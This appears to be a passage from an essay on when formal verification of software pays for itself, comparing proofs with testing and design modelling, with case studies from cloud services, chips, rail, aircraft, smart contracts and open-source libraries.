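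Whether verification is worthwhile for the provider depends mainly on how much it reduces the probability of failure. The provider could be wrong about either cost by a factor of nearly four and still come out ahead, and a careful planner can usually estimate costs more accurately than that. The reduction is much harder to estimate, since even ten years without a failure reveal little about the true rate. It also can't exceed the initial probability of failure. If good testing has already lowered that to 0.1% a year, even a perfect proof is worth at most $1 million a year to the provider, which is less than it costs. The provider can't easily check its estimate afterwards either because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, an avoided failure has hardly any measurable consequence.

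The rule also treats a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar today. At 8% interest, recovering $10 million over ten years takes about $1.5 million a year, so the proof must return $2.5 million a year instead of $2 million. This makes little difference to either company, but it would matter to one near the break-even point.

### What cheaper methods leave for a proof to catch

AWS's work on Cedar, its language for access rules, allows a direct comparison of proof and testing. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team proved properties of a short model written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tested the production code against that model on millions of random inputs. The team also used property-based testing, in which an engineer states a property and a tool generates inputs to try to break it.

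The proofs led to four bugs and the two kinds of testing to 21. The proofs covered only the model, while the tests also covered the production code, including a parser that had no model, so the counts don't show that testing was five times as good. The order of work also affected the counts, because testing caught three violations of one property before the team had finished proving it.

Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that testing missed. Six involved malformed inputs or functions that the tests never exercised, and broader tests would probably have caught them. The other three needed inputs that a random generator almost never produces. One of these made the policy type checker run forever, and the team found it only when Lean required a proof that the checker always stops. Once testing is good, bugs like these three are the ones left for a proof to find.

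The team fuzzes each of eight targets for six hours a day on four virtual processors, which costs under $3,000 a year at 4 cents per processor-hour. Most of the cost of testing is engineers' time, because naively generated inputs mostly exercise the error handling.

Other evidence suggests that cheaper methods can prevent many serious failures. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of distributed systems, which found that mishandled non-fatal errors had triggered 92% of catastrophic failures. Engineers can look for such mishandling by injecting faults, and Amazon's retail site ran 733 fault-injection experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale. For ShardStore, the S3 software that AWS judged too large to verify fully, Amazon Science reports that the specifications for the lighter checks added about 14% to the code, whereas other approaches typically multiply it two to ten times. Hillel Wayne,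 in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, argues that going from 90% correct to 99% is much easier than going from 99% to 100%. He thinks full proofs of code are a waste of money for most of the industry.

Another illustrative table shows how this affects the calculation for one component when the cheaper methods are applied first, followed by a proof at the original price of $2 million a year.

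| Step | Yearly cost | Failure probability afterwards | Worth to the provider | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few tests (starting point) | – | 5% | – | – |
| Thorough tests and review | $100,000 | 2% | $30 million | $600,000 |
| Fuzzing and property-based tests | $50,000 | 1% | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Proof | $2 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $100,000 |

The provider should take all three steps and the firm should stop after two.

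### Cheap things first

Mike Dodds, who wrote Galois' account of selling verification projects, reached the same conclusion. He writes that when clients with no test suite ask whether a proof is the best use of their money, he can't honestly say yes. More tests would cost less, and a testing project would be more predictable and easier to staff. For the price of the proof, the client could probably try several other methods or cover several parts of the system.

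Dodds calls one response to this "gold plating", which means using proofs only after exhausting everything cheaper. Galois' own proofs of AWS's cryptographic code are an example, because most of that code came from OpenSSL, a widely used library that experts had audited for years. But he concedes that gold plating limits the market to a few critical components at the most cautious and best-funded organizations. In the rule, *d* is small once cheaper methods have been exhausted, so only a very large *B* can make up for it.

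Dodds also objects that most of a proof's benefit comes at the end, whereas tests find a few bugs on the first day and a few more on the next. Clients ask what they would get for a given time and budget, and the answer is often a set of definitions. When he proposes four times the time and eight times the money, most clients don't call back.

The clients have a sound reason, which the break-even rule leaves out: they might have to cancel. Take a proof that returns $2.2 million a year, just above the $2 million it needs. If the company finishes it, it comes out $2 million ahead over ten years. Now add a 30% chance that the company cancels halfway, after spending $5 million. The expected result is

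> 0.7 × $2 million − 0.3 × $5 million = −$0.1 million.

The provider has so much to gain that it can accept this risk. A company near the break-even point can't, so it should ask for a small first project that is useful on its own, such as a proof about one function or a specification its testers can use.

### When AI makes proof one of the cheap methods

The case for using cheaper methods first depends on proofs being expensive. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) reports an average verification cost of $2.19 for each operation that a web service offers, and compares this with the $52 an hour that an American test engineer earns, which makes it equal to about two and a half minutes of the engineer's pay. The comparison understates the cost of verification, because the $2.19 excludes the people who must check that the theorems state the right properties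 and the theorems the system fails to prove. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) found that verifying a program took less time than running many tests on it, although so far only on small examples.

If proofs get this cheap, a company could replace some of its tests with them. The smaller firm, for example, would start from a 5% failure probability and pay the AI price of $200,000 a year for a proof.

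| Choice | Yearly cost | Yearly loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests and fuzzing | $150,000 | $800,000 | $650,000 |
| Tests, fuzzing and a proof | $350,000 | $900,000 | $550,000 |
| Proof only | $200,000 | $900,000 | $700,000 |

Adding a proof to good tests loses money, but replacing the tests with a proof comes out slightly ahead.

The last row assumes that a proof alone brings the failure probability down to 0.5%, which is doubtful. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), kirancodes fuzzed a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the software that runs all Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be correct, and a crash in a part of the library that nobody had verified. Without tests, both bugs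 would have gone unnoticed. Dodds also doubts that proofs can replace all other checks, because code review has benefits besides finding bugs and certifiers often require particular tests.

AI may also increase what a proof saves. The trading firm Jane Street had thought for 25 years that proofs weren't worth the cost, apart from special cases such as hardware design. In June 2026 it announced that it was building a team for them, partly because AI models now help with the proofs and partly because its programmers spend a lot of time checking code that AI agents write, which proofs could partly replace. Dodds (2026), in *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?*, also thinks the need for verification is growing while its cost may be falling.

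This kind of benefit belongs under *s*. Suppose ten engineers each spend one day a week reviewing AI-written changes to a critical component. That review takes two person-years annually, or $500,000 at the $250,000 rate. If proofs saved half of it, the firm would gain $250,000 a year, more than the proof's AI price, even if the component would never have failed without them. The gain depends heavily on how much time engineers spend reading the specifications. Jane Street has published no results yet, and it has unusual advantages, including control of the programming language it uses and programmers who ask for such tools.

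### Models of designs

In *Formal Methods* (2024), AWS engineer Marc Brooker argues almost the opposite of Dodds. He writes that engineers who build large-scale, distributed or critical low-level systems without formal methods are probably wasting time and money. One reason is that software teams usually design and build at the same time, so they find design mistakes after writing the code and have to rewrite it. Another is that changes become many times more expensive once a system has customers, because customers come to depend on every detail of its behaviour, including details nobody promised.

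Dodds and Brooker are discussing different methods. Dodds sells proofs that a program's code meets its specification. Brooker mostly recommends modelling the design before anyone writes the code, using TLA+ or P, a similar language that looks more like ordinary programming. They hold similar views on proofs of code, which Brooker and Desai reserve for critical security boundaries such as authorization and virtualization.

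In *The Business Case for Formal Methods*, Wayne gives a small example of a design bug. Companies trade carbon credits, and the owner of a credit may offer it to several buyers at once. Acme offers a credit to Nologo and Brandco. Brandco accepts and owns it. Then Nologo accepts Acme's old offer, and the system transfers the credit from Brandco to Nologo, although Brandco never offered it. Wayne wrote the model in five minutes, and the model checker found the sequence in two seconds. A proof that the code follows this design would not have caught the bug unless the specification also ruled out such transfers.

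Real designs take longer, but still only weeks. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes an AWS engineer who spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling an algorithm with a known bug. Several reviews had missed the bug, which surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found it in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but the checker showed that the same problem could still occur by another route.

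At $250,000 per person-year, three weeks to learn the method and two to write a model cost about $24,000. With two more weeks of upkeep each year, the cost averages about $12,000 a year over ten years. The smaller firm, which needed a ten-point reduction to justify a proof, breaks even if the model cuts the yearly probability of a $20 million failure by 0.06 percentage points. Avoided rework reduces the required cut further. A model that saves one engineer two months of rewriting, worth about $42,000, pays for itself before launch. This saving doesn't depend on the size of the loss or the amount of traffic, so small firms can benefit too.

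Most figures for such savings come from people with a commercial interest in the methods. Wayne, for example, teaches them for a living. His best small-firm case is eSpark Learning, where he led a project in which two days of modelling caught bugs that he says would have cost $200,000 a year in revenue and another $100,000 in maintenance. Good testing might have caught some of those bugs. Brooker offers only his own experience. But a model costs so little that a firm could still come out ahead if the savings were a tenth of what advocates claim.

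Engineers can't be sure that the code matches the model, as Newcombe and colleagues acknowledge. AWS now reduces this uncertainty by checking the logs of some running systems against their models. A model checker also tests only the properties that engineers write down. One AWS model missed a bug because the engineers hadn't checked that the system would always make progress.

Brooker says modelling suits systems whose requirements are stable and well understood. It is a poor fit for user interfaces, websites and pricing rules, because their requirements follow users' opinions and change too soon for the design work to be worthwhile. A summary of his interview in Antithesis' *Scaling Correctness* also lists control planes, the software that sets up and manages a service, as a poor fit. But AWS did model the control-plane software for DNS behind its October 2025 outage, once the outage had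 given it a reason to. Wayne wouldn't model anything that takes less than a week to build.

### What practitioners look for

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who prove code correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. They didn't study model checking, so their results are relevant to Dodds's argument but not to Brooker's.

| Point raised | Interviewees, out of 29 |
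|---|---|
| How critical the software is | 22 |
| Combining proofs with tests or other methods | 13 |
| Difficulty of maintaining proofs | 12 |
| Clear requirements | 11 |
| Cost against benefit, as a barrier | 10 |
| How widely people use the code | 8 |

Three of these are conditions for a worthwhile proof and correspond roughly to terms in the rule. Criticality is the loss *B*. Clear requirements reduce the cost *U*, since nobody can write a specification without them. Wide use is the scale that people usually credit for AWS's proofs. Nearly three times as many interviewees mentioned criticality as wide use, which fits the worked example, where the size of the loss determined the result for the smaller firm.

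The counts are weak evidence, though. The interviewers asked open questions, such as where verification is most useful, and someone who didn't mention wide use may still think it matters. Most of the interviews concerned industrial projects, but 27 of the 30 people were students or senior researchers, and 17 help develop the tools they use. They have good reason to think well of proofs, yet ten of them brought up cost as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive".

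The interviewees wanted to start proofs early, while engineers can still shape the code to make it easy to verify. But they also wanted to wait until the code had stopped changing, so that they wouldn't have to keep repairing the proofs. Starting early lowers *U* and raises *k*, so a company has to estimate both to decide when to start.

### Common errors

Each of these mistakes can make a losing proof look like a good investment.

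- Counting losses that others bear. For the earlier provider, whose failure would cost it $300 million and everyone else $1.2 billion, this makes a proof look five times as valuable as it is to the company. The larger figure is the right one for a government deciding whether to require the proof.
- Comparing with no testing. From a 5% failure probability, a proof is worth $900,000 a year to the smaller firm. After thorough tests and fuzzing it is worth $100,000.
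- Forgetting upkeep. At AI prices, the up-front cost comes to $100,000 a year, which is exactly what the smaller firm gains. Upkeep adds another $100,000, and the firm loses that much every year.
- Assuming that a proof removes all risk. If the failure probability fell from 1% to zero, the firm would gain $200,000 a year and just break even at AI prices. But the specification can be wrong, and attackers can get in through code the proof doesn't cover, so some of the 1% always remains.

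## Industries that pay for proofs: chips, rail, aircraft and smart contracts

Chip makers, railway suppliers, aircraft makers and some developers of financial software also pay for proofs, though most have far less traffic than AWS. Comparing them with AWS helps show which of its conditions are necessary for a proof to be worth paying for. The relevant questions for each industry are how many uses share the proof, how uniform those uses are, who bears the loss from a failure, and what else the company gets for its money.

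### Chips

A chip maker designs a circuit once and then manufactures many identical copies, often millions, so one proof covers them all. The maker usually can't change the circuit after selling it, and a serious mistake may mean replacing the chips.

In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided inaccurately. Intel (1994) put the rate at one imprecise result in nine billion random divisions. At first it replaced chips only for customers it judged to need a replacement, but after weeks of criticism it offered a new chip to any owner who asked. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and written-off inventory. According to the same report, sales of Pentium computers still set records that December, so Intel's loss came from replacing and writing off chips rather than from losing customers.

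*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) reports that Intel has concentrated on proving its arithmetic circuits. It has proved the correctness of the circuits that compute results in every Core processor since 2005. The main technique is symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator feeds zeros and ones into a model of the circuit, whereas a symbolic simulator can also feed in variables. An AND gate that receives *a* and 1 outputs *a*, and one that receives *a* and *b* outputs the formula "*a* and *b*". The formula at the end of the circuit covers every possible input, and a program compares it with the specification. Testing could not cover every input, because an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 of them, and a chip that tried 2.66 billion a second would need more than 10^31 years.

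Before the Core i7, Intel mostly used proofs to supplement testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how Intel replaced most tests with proofs for that chip's execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the computing. The cluster carries out over 2,700 kinds of elementary operation. Engineers still tested basic functions early on, but they dropped coverage testing, in which a team lists every interesting situation and generates random inputs until the tests have covered nearly all of them.

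The work took about 20 person-years, or $5 million at the rate used earlier. A normal testing team for such a cluster is about the same size, perhaps slightly smaller, so the proofs cost Intel little more than the tests they replaced. Even if they had saved nothing on tests, cutting the chance of another $475 million charge by about one percentage point would have covered their cost.

Three bugs still reached manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues trace three of the five to incorrect specifications and the other two to circuits that the engineers hadn't yet finished verifying.

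Kaivola and colleagues, like Dodds, report that proofs look like a poor investment after diligent testing, because few bugs remain. Proving only part of a cluster doesn't save much testing. Random tests also hit situations that nobody thought to list, so engineers still need to run them over the verified part to reach the rest. Intel could therefore save on tests only by replacing most of them at once. It could do this because earlier projects had left it with reusable code and known strategies for each type of circuit, and later projects were considerably easier still. Intel spread the cost of its methods over successive designs as well as over the copies of each one.

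Engineers later used the same infrastructure to look for security flaws. Some operations leave part of their result undefined, and the circuit may then output data left over from an earlier operation, possibly a secret. Because every input has a name in a symbolic simulator, engineers could search an operation's result for names other than those of its own inputs. With moderate extra effort, Bar Kama and Kaivola found several previously unknown leaks.

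Most chip projects do less than Intel, checking only selected properties of a design, for example that two units never write to the same wire at once. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?*, more than a third of projects designing ASICs, chips with circuits fixed for one purpose, use such checks, and about half do when the design has more than ten million gates. The writer's company sells verification services, but the figures come from a 2022 survey by Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design tools, and Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA reports that use of these checks has grown 4.2% a year since 2012.

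The share of projects using formal checks is almost a quarter for FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after delivery. This fits the idea that proofs are worth more when a product is hard to patch, but FPGA designs have also tended to be smaller, and formal checks are less common on small designs anyway. Some flaws in ordinary processors can also be fixed after delivery. Intel said it could fix a flaw in the Pentium II with a software update and expected to replace no chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997).

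Chip makers also face a more routine loss. If engineers find a serious bug in the first manufactured samples, they have to correct the design and manufacture it again, which costs millions of dollars and delays the chip by months, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Only 24% of projects in the 2022 survey got the first samples right, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Logical or functional mistakes contributed to more than half of the repeats, so very roughly 40% of projects paid for a repeat that involved one. If such a repeat costs $10 million including the delay, and formal checks prevent a quarter of them, the checks save an average of $1 million per project. Under the break-even rule, a chip maker can justify its checks with a much smaller loss than AWS faces because the checks reduce the probability of that loss by much more.

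Semiconductor Engineering goes further and claims that using formal methods in time would have prevented every repeat manufacturing run caused by a logic flaw. That is probably too strong. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents got their first chip samples right, down from 14.4% in 2024. (The 24% from 2022 isn't directly comparable, because the survey changed how it recruits participants, as Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* describes.) Siemens EDA names no single cause for the fall. But its *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that a product can fail even when every formal property of its design holds, because its circuits, built-in software and power management interact in ways that nobody specified.

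### Rail

Paris metro line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its engineers wrote the safety software with the B method, in which developers prove a program correct while they build it. They start with an abstract model, which contains the data, the properties that must always hold, and the operations that change the data. In a simplified model of a metro, the main property might be that no two trains occupy the same section of track:

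> For all trains *t* and *u* with *t* ≠ *u*: section(*t*) ≠ section(*u*).

The operation Enter(*t*, *s*) moves train *t* into section *s* if no train is there. If no two trains were in the same section before the move, the same is true after it. For any two trains, if neither is *t*, neither has moved, so they are still in different sections. If one of them is *t*, it is now in *s* and the other is elsewhere, because *s* was empty.

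The developers then refine the model in steps. They might replace the abstract record of each train's position with an array that has one entry per section, and prove that the array version does only what the abstract version allows. When the model is concrete enough, a program translates it into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

For line 14, engineers wrote about 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada, and proved about 29,000 statements. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives figures for the Roissy airport shuttle, which opened in 2007. The program that controls each section of its track has 186,440 lines of safety-critical Ada, 256,653 lines of B and 62,056 proofs. Both projects needed about one proof for every three lines of Ada.

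Tools found most of these proofs automatically. Engineers finished the other 3.3% to 8.1% by hand, or 1,400 to 2,200 proofs, according to *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Mentre, 2014), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. If one person finished ten a day, 2,200 proofs would take about a year. seL4 has less than a tenth as much code as line 14, yet its two main proofs took 11 person-years. The comparison favors B because the year doesn't include writing the models, and because B developers choose data structures that make the proofs easy.

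Engineers found no bugs in the line 14 software after completing the proofs, either in testing or in service. Most of the evidence for this comes from companies with an interest in the method. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes a statement that line 14 had not had a single malfunction since 1998. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), by CLEARSY, which sells the main B tool, reports that the software was still in service when Paris extended the line that year. Even if both are right, by the rule of three, 26 years without a failure shows by itself only that the yearly failure rate is probably below 12%.

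Safety standards require much more. Signalling software of this kind has to meet SIL4, the highest safety level. For a function that runs continuously, that means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on a single system. The standards therefore also set requirements for how suppliers develop the software. They recommend formal methods at this level, but suppliers can use other approved techniques.

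A collision would mostly harm passengers, but a rail line can't open without approval, and an operator won't pay for a system it can't use. A supplier that provides too little assurance will therefore almost certainly lose the contract, in addition to facing the small chance of an accident.

A proof can also prevent delays. Atelier B (2021), a presentation about the B tool of that name, traces the B method's use in Paris to problems in Lyon, where planning for metro line D began in 1979. Engineers automated the line during construction. The automatic pilot ran into budget and scheduling problems, and they finished it only in 1992. RATP, the Paris operator, then chose B for its first fully automated line. CLEARSY quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert, who in 1998 called the resulting software "almost perfect the first time".

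Rail suppliers can reuse proof tools across metro lines, but they have only a handful of projects to spread the cost over. RATP, the French railways and a research institute backed a five-year, €3 million programme to turn the prototype B tool into one that industry could use. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes Siemens's later use of B on New York's Canarsie line, and Siemens also used it on lines in São Paulo and Barcelona. With Paris and Roissy, that makes five lines, or €600,000 of tool development each.

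### Aircraft

Aircraft makers sell more copies than metro builders, and they also need a regulator's approval. Their software usually has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard that sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets a manufacturer meet some of these objectives with proofs instead of tests or reviews. For example, the manufacturer can prove that a function meets its detailed requirements instead of running unit tests, which try the function on chosen inputs. The manufacturer has to explain why its method never accepts a false claim. It also has to test the program on the aircraft's hardware, because the proof holds only if the hardware behaves as described.

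Before the supplement existed, Airbus proved functions instead of unit-testing them for parts of the A380's software. Whether this saves money depends largely on how often the code changes. Suppose a function takes three days to test and four to prove, and each later change takes one day of new testing or half a day of proof repair. The two methods take the same total time after two changes, and proof takes less from then on. If changes break many proofs, as some did in seL4, testing may stay cheaper.

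A proof could have been worth a lot to the high-assurance manufacturer that Galois described if its certifier had accepted the proof in place of the company's millions of handwritten tests.

Proofs can also let an aircraft's processors do more work. Flight software has to finish each task by a deadline, so engineers plan for the worst-case execution time, the longest a task could take. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert, a compiler proven to produce machine code that behaves like the source program, cut this time by 12% for some Airbus software. The likely reason is that manufacturers often switch off a compiler's optimizations, because they fear errors or because optimized code is harder to compare with the source, and a proof removes much of that worry. With a 12% cut, the same processor can run about 14% more of this work, which is useful when replacing the processor would mean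 certifying the new one.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Anyone can send it a request, and its developers often can't change it after release. The code is usually short, but a single contract may hold hundreds of millions of dollars.

Balancer runs contracts in which people pool tokens for others to trade against. On November 3, 2025, attackers stole about $128 million from some of its version 2 pools. Balancer's preliminary report two days later, as summarized by AMBCrypto, traced the theft to a rounding error.

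These contracts convert token amounts to a common scale, calculate with them and convert the results back. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) explains that the contracts rounded inconsistently in the two directions, which distorted the pool's calculated value and so the price of its tokens. Each rounding loses less than one unit, which hardly matters when a pool holds a million units. But if attackers first trade a balance down to a handful of units, rounding 9.9 to 9 is an error of 9%. By chaining many such trades, they could push down the price of the pool's tokens and profit from the difference. According to Rekt's commentary on the theft, *Balancer*, the developers had noted in the code that they expected this rounding to have minimal effect.

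Balancer had paid for a lot of checking. Certora (2025), its formal verification firm, says that over their four years of joint work every version went through several audits and some formal verification, with rewards for reported bugs. But Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), whose firm OpenZeppelin audited earlier versions, say that the flaw was introduced after their audits. The race condition in DynamoDB's address software also came from changes to a design that had been sound.

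Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* adds that the formal work covered only parts of the protocol. To rule out this theft, a proof would have needed a property something like this:

> Starting from any state of the pool, no sequence of trades lowers the value of a pool token.

Proving a weaker property, such as that each trade rounds in the pool's favour, might not have been enough. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) warns that this simple rule no longer catches such edge cases, and recommends writing down and testing a contract's invariants more thoroughly. This can be done without a full proof. When Nethermind worked on another pool contract, writing the specification exposed a rounding error before anyone attempted a proof. Balancer addressed the problem in version 3 with a simpler design, in which all pools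 calculate to 18 decimal places and one central contract does the scaling.

Depositors bore most of the loss. BlockSec puts the theft at over $125 million, and rescuers reportedly recovered about $45 million, leaving roughly $80 million missing. Balancer suffered too, as its deposits fell from $443 million to $186 million. The theft explains about half of that drop, and withdrawals probably explain much of the rest, though falling token prices may have contributed. Balancer's depositors could leave within minutes, so its revenue was at far greater risk than CrowdStrike's.

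Proofs of contract code address only a minority of crypto losses. Nethermind estimates that around 80% of the losses in 2025 began outside the blockchain, with stolen keys or people tricked into giving attackers access. It attributes 15% to 20% of the total of about $3.5 billion, or roughly $500 million to $700 million, to faulty code. It argues that the whole industry spends too little on formal verification, almost certainly less than $100 million a year.

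Nethermind discloses that it sells such proofs. The larger problem is that it compares total losses with total spending, when the relevant figure is how much loss additional proofs would prevent. If another $100 million of proofs cut code losses by 20%, they would save $100 million to $140 million and roughly break even. If they cut losses by 10%, they would lose money. Balancer's loss, roughly a fifth of the year's total from faulty code, happened despite some formal verification work, so a 20% cut isn't safe to assume.

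Nethermind's case is stronger for components that many contracts rely on. Some blockchains bundle thousands of transactions and publish a short cryptographic proof that the result is right. A small program called a verifier checks that proof, and a mistake in it could affect everything that depends on the result. Verifiers are short and have clear boundaries, so formally verifying one takes little effort and protects a lot of money. Verifying a contract that others copy has a similar benefit on a smaller scale. The Balancer attack also worked on projects that had reused Balancer's code, and a formal proof that ruled it out could have protected them too, at no cost to them.

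### Whether scale is necessary or sufficient

Formal verification can be worth its cost without scale. Paris paid for proofs on one driverless rail line, with one operator and a few dozen trains, because nobody would have approved the system without strong assurance. A smart contract that processes few requests can also justify a proof if it holds enough money and the people who pay for the proof would bear the loss from a bug.

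It is harder to tell whether scale is sufficient. Other cloud companies have published less than AWS about their proofs, but that is poor evidence that they have verified less. AWS believes that proofs win customers, so it has a reason to describe them, while a company that competes on price or features may keep the same work internal. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report uses at NVIDIA and Lockheed Martin in *ESBMC*, a survey of their own model checker for C and other languages. They have an interest in the tool's reputation, and using a model checker is much less than proving a whole component. Still, firms can use formal methods without publicizing them much.

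Comparisons within one company are better evidence because they hold its culture and budget roughly constant. AWS proved its authorization engine correct but not ShardStore, a part of S3 that it judged too large to prove despite S3's heavy traffic. Intel sold millions of Pentiums before making its first concerted effort to prove floating-point circuits correct, which it did on the next design. By then, a flaw in the Pentium's division circuit had cost it $475 million, and researchers had methods that could just about handle circuits of that size. Both companies operated at large scale, but each proved a component correct only when the available tools could handle it.

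These comparisons show what companies chose, and companies can choose badly. A proof of the token rule that Microsoft's business email service failed to enforce in 2023 might well have been worth its price, since the rule was short and the service had customers all over the world. If so, the service's scale justified a proof but didn't lead Microsoft to carry one out, perhaps because most of the harm fell on its customers.

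| | How many uses share the proof | How uniform they are | Who bears the loss | What else the proof returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | up to millions of copies, plus later designs that reuse the work | identical copies | mostly the maker, through replacements and repeated manufacturing | fewer tests, and a way to find data leaks |
| Rail | a handful of lines, with several controllers on each | same program, different track layouts | mostly passengers, but the supplier can't sell without approval | approval, and fewer late delays |
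| Aircraft | hundreds or thousands of aircraft | same certified software on each version of a model | passengers, airlines and the maker | replaces some required tests, and can allow faster code |
| Smart contracts | one contract and any copies of it, or everything that relies on a shared verifier | same code for every user | mostly depositors, though developers can lose their users within days | evidence for cautious investors, and a clearer specification |

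## Industries that do not pay for proofs, and who could pay for them

A chip maker or railway supplier loses money directly when its design fails or a regulator rejects it, so it can hope to earn back the cost of a proof. Most software developers are less able to do so. A company that writes its own payroll program can spread the cost over only a few uses and must keep updating the program's rules. A maker of connected devices may sell hundreds of thousands of copies, but its customers suffer much of the harm when one fails. The developers of an open-source library, whose code anyone may use for free, can have billions of users and almost no income.

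### Business software

*Formal Methods at Scale*, by Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, gives five reasons cryptography suits proof: published standards specify the algorithms, the code is limited in size, it has clear interfaces, it rarely changes, and failures have severe security consequences. A payroll program is a poor fit because it usually lacks the first four. Nobody has written down everything it should do, it exchanges data with many other systems, and tax rules change every year.

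Older programs are also hard to verify because a proof needs an exact mathematical definition of the programming language. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, exists in many vendors' versions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites researchers who attempted a definition in the 1990s and admitted that it applied to only "40% of COBOL".

The same essay estimates the cost of proving large programs by extrapolating from seL4, the verified kernel, on the assumption that effort grows with the square of the code's length:

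> person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)².

A payroll program of 200,000 lines would then take 8,000 person-years to verify, or $2 billion at $250,000 each. If AI made the work a hundred times cheaper, it would still cost $20 million. Spread over 500 clerks and ten years, that is $4,000 per clerk per year. The estimate is probably much too high, because the parts of a kernel depend on one another far more than the parts of a payroll program do. But even a tenth of that cost would be hard to justify for rules that serve one company and change every January.

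A large loss doesn't necessarily make a proof the right purchase. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange introduced a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight Capital, a US trading firm, changed its software to take part. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still had an old, unused function, which the new orders activated, and Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight bore the loss itself, so it had a strong reason to prevent it. But a proof of the new code would not have covered the eighth server, and a script comparing the versions on all eight would have caught the mistake at almost no cost.

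Some business programs contain a small part with stable rules. A rule such as "every sale enters the ledger exactly once" doesn't change with each year's taxes, so a vendor that sold the same ledger to thousands of companies might well recover the cost of proving that it follows the rule. Accounting errors can also do serious harm. Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office, reported nonexistent shortfalls in branch accounts, which led to over 900 false accusations of fraud by Bernardi and colleagues' count.

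### Devices whose users bear the harm

In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought that year. Without it, someone near a patient could use commercially available equipment to drain the battery or change the pacing. The agency knew of no patients harmed by such an attack. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes and carried a 0.003% risk that the pacemaker would stop working completely. That would be about 14 patients if all 465,000 had the update.

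The fix made the pacemaker refuse commands from any equipment that couldn't show it was authorized. This is a short rule, much like the deny rule that AWS proved. A $2 million proof would have added about $4.30 to the cost of each pacemaker, so there were enough pacemakers to spread the cost.

The maker had less reason to pay, however. If each visit took $100 worth of a clinic's and a patient's time, the visits would have cost $46.5 million, and the maker would not automatically have owed any of it. Patients also bore the risk of the update and would have borne the harm of an attack. Few people compare pacemaker software before surgery, so patients could hardly have rewarded a safer design.

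Still, a security review at the design stage would probably have been a better remedy than a proof. It would have been cheaper and more likely to reveal that the rule was missing or too weak. A proof can only show that a system follows the rules people have written.

### Libraries with users and no revenue

OpenSSL is an open-source library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out the bug. At the time OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contract work, and had one full-time developer.

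A dozen or so companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to neglected open-source projects, but only after the Heartbleed disaster. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, which were reasonable things to fund first because the project had lacked both.

Researchers produced verified alternatives. HACL* is a library of cryptographic algorithms that its developers wrote and verified in the F* language and then translated to C. Fiat-Crypto generates the arithmetic code that many encryption methods need, along with a proof that it is correct.

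| | Who paid | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | European Research Council, the French institute Inria, Microsoft Research | Firefox, the Linux kernel, the Python language |
| Fiat-Crypto | US National Science Foundation, with a Google research award | Google's BoringSSL library, and through it Chrome and Android; the Linux kernel |
| seL4 | Australian, US, British and German public bodies, and the seL4 Foundation's members | an air-traffic voice system, British government systems, defence projects |

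Public money paid for most of this work, though Microsoft and Google contributed. seL4 has a long list of funders because different agencies paid for different proofs. Trustworthy Systems thanks the Australian Research Council for funding security proofs on RISC-V, an open processor design. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with funding the proof on 64-bit Arm processors. Germany's Cyberagentur has launched five research projects on verified systems, two of which include work on seL4, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

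### Why each user waits

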